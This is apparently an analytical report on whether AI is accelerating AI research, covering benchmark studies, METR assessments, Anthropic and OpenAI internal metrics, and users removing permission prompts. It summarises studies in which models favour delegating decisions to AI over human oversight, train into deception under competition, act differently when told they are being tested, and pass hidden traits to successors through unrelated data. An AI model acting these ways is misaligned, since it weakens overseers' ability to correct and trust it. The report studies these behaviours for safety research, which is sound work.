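Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested various models on 129 such decisions from real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each case the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

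This sample favours the models, because the researcher had gone wrong at all 129 moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both figures held in general, researchers would have to go wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions for the model to have the better idea more than half the time. The 20% may slightly understate the models' ability, since a model presumably gets no credit for suggesting the same good step as the researcher. But the judge also had to guess how untried suggestions would have worked out.

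The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the models have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. In every session, a person had already decided what to investigate.

### From test scores to useful work

A high AI score on a well-defined task doesn't guarantee that people using AI get more done. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task, and the developers took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to discount its own employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

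The trial used the tools of early 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer. METR's follow-up in 2026 suggested a speed-up but could not measure it reliably, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they especially wanted it for. Leaving out those tasks probably made the experiment understate the benefit.

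METR also asked maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the changes, and newer ones may well do better. Some objections concerned the code's quality rather than whether it worked, which might matter less if AI systems designed their successors and no person had to read the code again. Still, a model can reach the top of this benchmark, as recent ones have, while much of its work would need revision before people accepted it.

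This evidence concerns ordinary software, so it bears mainly on the coding stage of AI research. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 found a similar pattern in research itself. The model did especially well when it got clear and plentiful feedback, as in the training contest. It was below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement, an open-ended research task and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR suspects that feedback in real AI research is sparser and more expensive than in most tests, and concluded that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. The assessment was preliminary and relied heavily on information from Anthropic, plus a few of METR's own tests.

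### The stage that nobody has tested

The evidence thins out towards the stages where no computer can quickly mark the answer.

| Stage of the loop | Evidence that AI can do it | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | Strong | The goal and the correctness checks |
| Post-training a model | Good for narrow targets, weaker for general ability | The benchmarks and the rules |
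| Designing experiments | Good where a score exists | The problem, the scoring and often a starting direction |
| Judging results | Mixed | Fresh test data and checks for cheating |
| Choosing problems | Almost none | The problem, or at least the field |

The AI Scientist is the closest to an exception in the last row because it generated its own ideas, but its developers set the topic and picked the papers to submit. None of these experiments had an AI system plan the main training run of a frontier model.

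Wen and colleagues question whether research taste matters as much as people think. If it just means picking directions that turn out to work, then trying many different directions might do as well. Anthropic similarly says that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But agents left to themselves converged on a few approaches in the weak-to-strong project, and in the follow-up, 98% of the methods they proposed for reducing flattery used the same published technique.

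Supplying variety may take little human effort, though. A short list of directions and a scoring rule were enough to guide 800 hours of agents' work. People could therefore remain essential to a successor chain while doing a very small share of its work, and they would slow it down only if they took a long time to choose problems or often chose badly.

It is hard to test whether AI could also take over choosing which research to pursue, because it can take months and an expensive training run to learn whether a line of research was worthwhile. A fair experiment would give agents and human researchers the same amount of compute, let each group choose its own projects, and compare how much the results improved a later model.

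## Experiments on AI advice, competition and inherited traits

An AI system might recommend dropping a human approval step because its client asked only about speed, because its developers had selected for fast results, or because it had aims of its own. Researchers could directly test the effect of competition by asking a model whether a company should keep the approval step, and checking whether its advice changes when a rival is close behind. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments that test either advice without a rival or competition without advice.

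### Advice on when people should decide

In the closest experiment, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026, *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*) had GPT-4o play the members of simulated company boards that voted on 154 proposals. Some proposals would hand executive decisions to autonomous AI agents, and the rest were ordinary changes to operations. Some of each kind contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or contradictory figures. A prompt gave all the members of a board the same attitude to AI.

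| Board's attitude | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Extra approval for flawed plans that delegate to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% | +27.8 points |
| Uses AI pragmatically | 100% | 77.0% | +36.4 points |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | +8.1 points |
| Stresses human oversight | 97.5% | 14.9% | −3.5 points |

The first and last rows mostly show that the model followed its instructions. The pragmatic board is more informative because its prompt emphasised accountability, yet it still approved flawed plans to delegate far more often than ordinary flawed plans. The gap was much smaller when the prompt didn't mention AI, so GPT-4o seems to have favoured delegation only slightly without that mention. The flaws in the delegation plans may also have been harder to spot, since the two kinds of plan were different texts.

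Mao and colleagues also tested how models rate people who want to keep human control. They took 566 real CVs and wrote four versions of each self-introduction, in which the candidate trusted AI, used it pragmatically, didn't mention it, or stressed verification and human authority over decisions. All seven models preferred each of the other versions to the one that stressed human authority. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pragmatic version beat the human-authority version by 72 percentage points, or about 86% to 14% if there were no ties. Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI increased the penalty in two of three comparisons. A company that let such a model screen its applicants might slowly lose the people most likely to defend a human approval step.

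A business goal can also make a model less likely to recommend alerting people to possible danger. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models company documents with ambiguous signs of danger, such as workplace accidents that had doubled twice but remained below the level at which regulators require a record. Without a stated goal, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials. This fell to 60.5% when the prompt told them to maximise profit. The prompt mentioned no rival, but competition would presumably affect an AI adviser partly through goals like this one.

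The profit prompt also warned against escalating routine matters, which could explain some of the drop. In a follow-up without that warning, a profit goal still made models 8.3 points more likely to dismiss a risk, although dismissing a risk is a different measure from telling the board. Goals of efficiency and growth had similar effects, and a safety goal had almost none. When the main experiment's prompt explained the costs of both needless and missed escalation, the models recommended telling the board in 66% of trials, which recovered some of the lost caution. This is what one would expect if part of the problem is what the client asks for.

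Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed its judgements, while o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini became over 15 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk. Every model escalated clear dangers whatever its goal. This is only mildly reassuring, because it will often be a borderline call whether an approval step is worth the delay.

Human advisers may be no better. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people endorsed high-risk fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time, while seven AI models never did. When an eager client kept pressing, people reported dropping their warnings in 16–26% of cases, and the models almost never dropped theirs. But So tested resistance to a goal that the client had set, which is different from resisting a client who likes a bad investment.

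AI advice can also influence the person who has to approve it. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they tried to check its answers, the model responded with more persuasion. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result suggests that a reviewer who questions an AI recommendation may get more persuasive arguments instead of better information.

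### Models under competition

The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* includes rivals, but the models play the companies instead of advising them. The company with the most progress at the end wins a large prize, but it may then lose everything, and this risk rises with the share of its moves that were unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. The choice of model could therefore matter a lot to a company seeking advice in a race.

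*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the human experiment on which the game is based, links people's unsafe choices to being behind. GPT-5-nano followed this pattern in races with three to five companies, choosing unsafe moves in 20% of decisions when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose unsafe moves in 63% of decisions when it led and 50% when it was last.

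An unsafe move puts only the company's own winnings at risk, so these percentages measure willingness to gamble more than concern for others. Some models also may not have understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

Competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. The table shows how often GPT-4o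 found each type of problem in the messages before and after this second version of the training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

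Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The percentage increases that El and Zou emphasise make the effect look bigger than it is. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled but stayed below Llama's rate before training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

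Still, rewarding whatever won was enough to produce dishonesty, even though nobody asked for it and neither model needed a goal of its own. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that selection can produce bad behaviour as a by-product, but weaker evidence about approval steps. El and Zou mainly compared the models before and after training, so some of the change may come from extra training on persuasive messages, regardless of which ones won. A misleading pitch can also succeed because customers can't check it, whereas a company can at least find out whether an adviser's plan saved time. But the company can't easily see the risk that the plan added, and an adviser rewarded for satisfying managers might learn not to mention it.

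### Urgency in simulated crises

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two early studies of models in simulated wars. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that all five models they tested tended to escalate, and another team got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

In the newest large study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models recommended what a state should do in 76 crises and conflicts. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike. The researchers then added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models. Because the added text both raised the stakes and suggested a strike,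 the result doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If advice about approval steps is equally erratic, a manager who wants to drop a step could keep asking until the model recommends dropping it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of urgency. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Moves were rated on a scale that ends at 1,000 with all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest move per game had a median of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's median was about 850 in both. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain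 part of GPT-5.2's jump, and it played only a handful of open-ended games.

If deadlines affected advice about approval in the same way, a company that tested its adviser in calm conditions would learn little about what the adviser would recommend in a close race. But these studies measure how far models escalate, not whether they would let a machine make the decision. A model could become more aggressive under a deadline and still insist that a person give the order.

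The wording of an experiment can also reveal its purpose. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 scores fell. A made-up question about human oversight might be just as obvious a test. If so, experiments that use such questions would overstate how much models support approval steps in ordinary use.

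### Preference for AI-made work

An AI system that helps decide who should review a model may have to compare people's work with machines' work. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between texts by people and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the AI-written product descriptions and texts about scientific papers.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined these results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If each model favoured only its own work, a company could correct for that by having another developer's model do the reviewing. But that reviewer will probably have the same bias as the first if models share a preference for AI-written text.

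Models may also favour machines as decision-makers. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-3.5 and the Claude 3 family, on six kinds of task. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they had to bet on a person or an algorithm after seeing how each had performed, they picked the better performer more often when it was the algorithm. The difference was significant in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task. A company that only asked a model whether it trusted human reviewers could therefore get a misleading answer.

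Models also favor AI when giving ordinary advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or business ideas, and AI appeared in 75% of the lists. That may be good advice, since nobody knows the right percentage. Their salary test is stronger evidence of bias. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, while real salaries for the matched AI jobs were under 3% higher. Overrating AI salaries is very different from overrating AI reviewers, but a model that did both would make human approval seem less worthwhile than it is.

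### What passes down a chain

A bias matters more if a model can pass it to its successor. The simplest way to do so is through training examples that people could read. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) had one model criticise and revise draft answers according to a written set of principles, then trained a second model on the revised answers. One set of principles described a virtuous agent with autonomy and a sense of its own worth, and another described an agent subordinate to people.

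The more training of this kind the "virtuous" models received, the more they favoured things like freedom from constant human monitoring. They also did especially well on ordinary safety tests, such as refusing to help make weapons, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen an improvement. The subordinate models showed the least resistance to control but were the easiest to misuse.

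In that experiment, a careful reader could have traced the trait to the principles. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers alone sometimes picked up the obsession. They also reported that harmful tendencies could pass in this way.

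The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched underlying models, and generally did not when they started from different ones. One explanation is that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's internal settings, or weights. Learning to imitate those traces moves a student with nearly the same weights towards the teacher, but does not have this effect on a different model.

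Later work disputes how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur when a company updates all of a model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they trained those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method. Researchers have also found the effect in small open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families.

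The finding means that reading the training data may not be enough to catch traits passed along a chain of successors. Suppose a model with a slight bias against human review writes programming exercises for its successor. A reviewer could remove every exercise that mentions approval, and the successor might still inherit the bias. Testing the successor's behaviour would be a better check than filtering the data, if the tests covered the right behaviour.

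These experiments don't show that every trait passes down, or that traits grow stronger with each generation. The students learned from a single teacher's output, while a company's training data come from many sources, which should dilute any one model's influence. As a hypothetical example, if each generation inherited 60% of a trait's strength, only about 8% would remain after five generations, whereas at 110% the trait would be about 60% stronger. Imitation alone gives no reason to expect more than 100%, but selection for fast results could strengthen an inherited bias against review in each generation.

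Because the hidden channel depends on the models being related, the fastest chains of successors are the most exposed to it. If a company saves time by training the same model further, each successor starts from nearly the same weights as the system that generated its training data. Training a new model from scratch should weaken the channel, but a company in a close race would be reluctant to wait for a full training run.

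## Measurements from inside AI companies

In an experiment, researchers choose the AI's task and how to score it. Companies can also count what AI does in their everyday research, where most problems come without a score. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such counts in 2026. These counts mostly measure activity, such as lines of code or the hours that agents spend running, and estimating the pace of AI progress from them requires several more assumptions.

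### Anthropic's code, surveys and ratings

Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% by May 2026. The share passed 90% in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

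The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures count the same thing, daily code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. No estimate of the pace of AI progress rose nearly as much.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer's output is eight times the 2024 level and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. It seems unlikely that people now type more code than they did then, and one employee reported not having written any for about five months. Perhaps the records undercount Claude's share, or a line of code now does less than it used to. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

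In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's 2025 trial is a reason to discount the estimate further, because developers in that trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May 2026, METR also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

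The share of research and development that Claude leads is the closest measure of how far AI systems design their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging its own share. A rater that consistently favoured AI would inflate the level more than the trend, and a small bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But the 26% may not include the work that matters most to the next model.

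### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than total human working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the hours of agents running in parallel are added together. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and warns against reading this as three days of human research. An agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that fixes a serious bug. The total could also understate the agents' work, since an agent may finish in ten minutes something that takes a person all afternoon.

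AI use within OpenAI's research organisation is also very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 of AI per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the 90th percentile was above $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over that time, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

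OpenAI's agents have become more successful at the tasks researchers give them, but a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by stage of research, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That measure probably understates AI's part in planning, because a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment can take thousands of lines. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

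OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions to one of its main internal channels for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked them up. One team has stopped holding its troubleshooting office hours. The drop in questions may be more informative than the rise in running time, because running time can go up without anybody benefiting, while people generally stop asking for help when they have found it elsewhere.

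### Why code, output and progress differ

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the estimate overstates the progress Anthropic gained. Much of the work AI adds is of this kind, worth doing only when it takes little effort.

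Amdahl's law applies to useful code too. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, instant coding would at most double the number of projects finished and the amount of code written.

The typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code as before. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done. He tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied this. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reader of the note said that easier coding had let a team try more product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before. If that is typical, much of the extra code goes into ideas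 that don't work out.

Even an accurate measure of output wouldn't show how much faster models are improving. A team that completes twice as many experiments doesn't make its models improve twice as fast, because ideas get harder to find and part of the improvement comes from larger training runs. OpenAI therefore expects overall progress to speed up less than the activity it measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures together, such as how researchers divide their time and how companies divide their compute, because no single measure follows automation or its effects perfectly.

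### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The alternative is to measure progress directly and then estimate how much of it AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

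METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
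|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The finding concerns well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. AP (2026) reported a broader claim, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider abilities, and Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

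With only a year of data, Anthropic could have made one big jump and then carried on at the old pace, though the recent unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the explanation was arguable from the released models alone, with Mythos Preview as the jump.

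Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Competition therefore makes acceleration both more worrying and harder to verify. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question.

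Bot Mutiny lists other points that bear on METR's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that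 the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

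Doubling the pace of progress is far from a fast takeoff. It fits two years of progress into one, whereas fitting three years into four months would take nine times the old pace. Whether the pace keeps rising matters more for a successor chain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

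### How much uplift would double the pace?

Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, disagree about how much faster researchers have to work before AI progress doubles. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, its staff estimated a fourfold uplift in their productivity. The company wrote that doubling progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude" larger, or about 40-fold. If that is right, AI can make a company's staff much more productive long before AI systems design their successors in quick succession.

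Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects first that "uplift" can mean several things. Working four times as fast at everything, meetings included, is worth much more than having four times as many colleagues. Both differ from saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, because people choose their work partly to suit the tools they have. Redwood uses the first meaning, and estimates the effect with a simple formula:

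software speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

It then assumes that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the remaining third. If researchers work four times as fast with the same compute, software improves about 2.15 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. For AI progress to double in speed, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires researchers to work about 5.3 times as fast.

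The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required speed-up falls from about 21 to 3.7 across that range. A required speed-up of 40 would imply a labour exponent of about 0.25 and a compute exponent of about 0.75. Redwood also cites a model by the AI Futures Project in which the required speed-up is about eight.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reaches a similar figure. Giving labour and compute equal weight, Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes a speed-up of four to nine times. Sustaining the doubled pace requires a larger speed-up, because a company that goes faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic may now need a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the current uplift at about 12 times.

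Redwood also claimed that real uplift in the spring was much lower than fourfold. Its best guess was 1.55, which by its formula would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, from shortly before the Mythos announcement, gave a similar outside estimate of about 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. If METR is right about the autumn, either these guesses were too low or uplift grew very quickly over the summer.

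METR's result also helps with the original dispute, though less than one might hope. Suppose progress has doubled and Redwood's formula has the right shape, but nobody knows the exponent. One can then work backwards from how fast researchers really are and how much of the extra pace AI caused, to find the labour speed-up that would double progress by itself:

| Actual labour speed-up | AI caused 80% of the extra pace | AI caused half of it |
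|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 18 times | 58 times |
| 6 times | 8 times | 19 times |

Anthropic's figure of 40 is plausible only if its staff judge their own speed accurately and AI caused little more than half of the acceleration. Staff probably overestimate their speed, as they have before, so I expect the true figure to be below 20.

### Capability trends outside Anthropic

The public Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check because it covers models from many developers. In December 2025, the highest score in Epoch AI's data was about 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score therefore rose by about 20 points in about a year, whereas it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

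If the scale has stayed the same, the frontier has recently moved about 1.4 times as fast as that trend, which happens to match METR's figure for all developers. The uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score alone means the ratio could be from 1.1 to 1.6. The ratio also depends heavily on when companies release their models, because it compares two record scores.

Anthropic's own figure may be higher partly because the company was catching up with Google. In the same data, its best model in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 150, so Anthropic gained 24 points while the frontier gained 20. METR offers two other explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

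METR's time horizon also shows signs of acceleration, but less clearly. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. This growth is extremely fast, but these three models alone don't show acceleration, because the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

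METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. As of its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take them. The measure was therefore least precise during the period when Anthropic seems to have sped up.

### AI, compute or new training methods

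Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning and with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which growth curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also attributed the change to reasoning models. A doubling of pace therefore doesn't prove that a chain of AI systems designing their successors has begun to accelerate.

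METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. METR also found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI is behind most of the acceleration, it has sped up progress mainly by making people faster.

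METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments still could. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased this compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

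Under Redwood's formula, if labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been, software improves 2.5 times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it improve only about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than half of the gain. The assumption that compute rises along with labour is weak, because an incentive to buy compute is not evidence that Anthropic managed to get it.

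In a software intelligence explosion, a chain of AI systems designing their successors on a fixed stock of chips would get only the part of the speed-up that comes from labour. A company could therefore double its pace while its compute grows and still be well short of what it needs to accelerate without that growth. This is true even if AI's success led the company to buy the compute, and so arguably caused the whole speed-up.

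The causes are harder to separate because a change in the pace of progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities, as METR pointed out in its July 2026 note on measuring AI's contribution. The scores from October 2026 therefore partly reflect work that people did with earlier, weaker systems. Anthropic cited this delay as reassurance about Mythos Preview, arguing that any acceleration behind that model came from earlier models. Redwood thinks the delay implies the opposite, because if weaker systems had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

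## What has happened to human approval steps in practice

The smallest human approval step in AI development is the permission prompt. Before a coding agent runs a command, such as deleting a file, it waits for the user to allow it. Users and companies have been removing these prompts quickly, and AI now does part of code review. But humans have exercised more control over the largest decisions, at least at OpenAI, which twice paused training in 2026 and then refused to release a model it had planned to sell.

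### Permission prompts

Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action by default, but many users changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool act without approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. People who reached 750 sessions in a few months were probably keen to delegate from the start, so experience may explain only part of the rise.

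Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people switch from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in is still oversight, but it works only if somebody is watching, and it may come too late for an action that can't be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from customers' own agents were irreversible.

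In the same sample, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, partly because nobody can approve every step of a very long job. AI research is mostly complex work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

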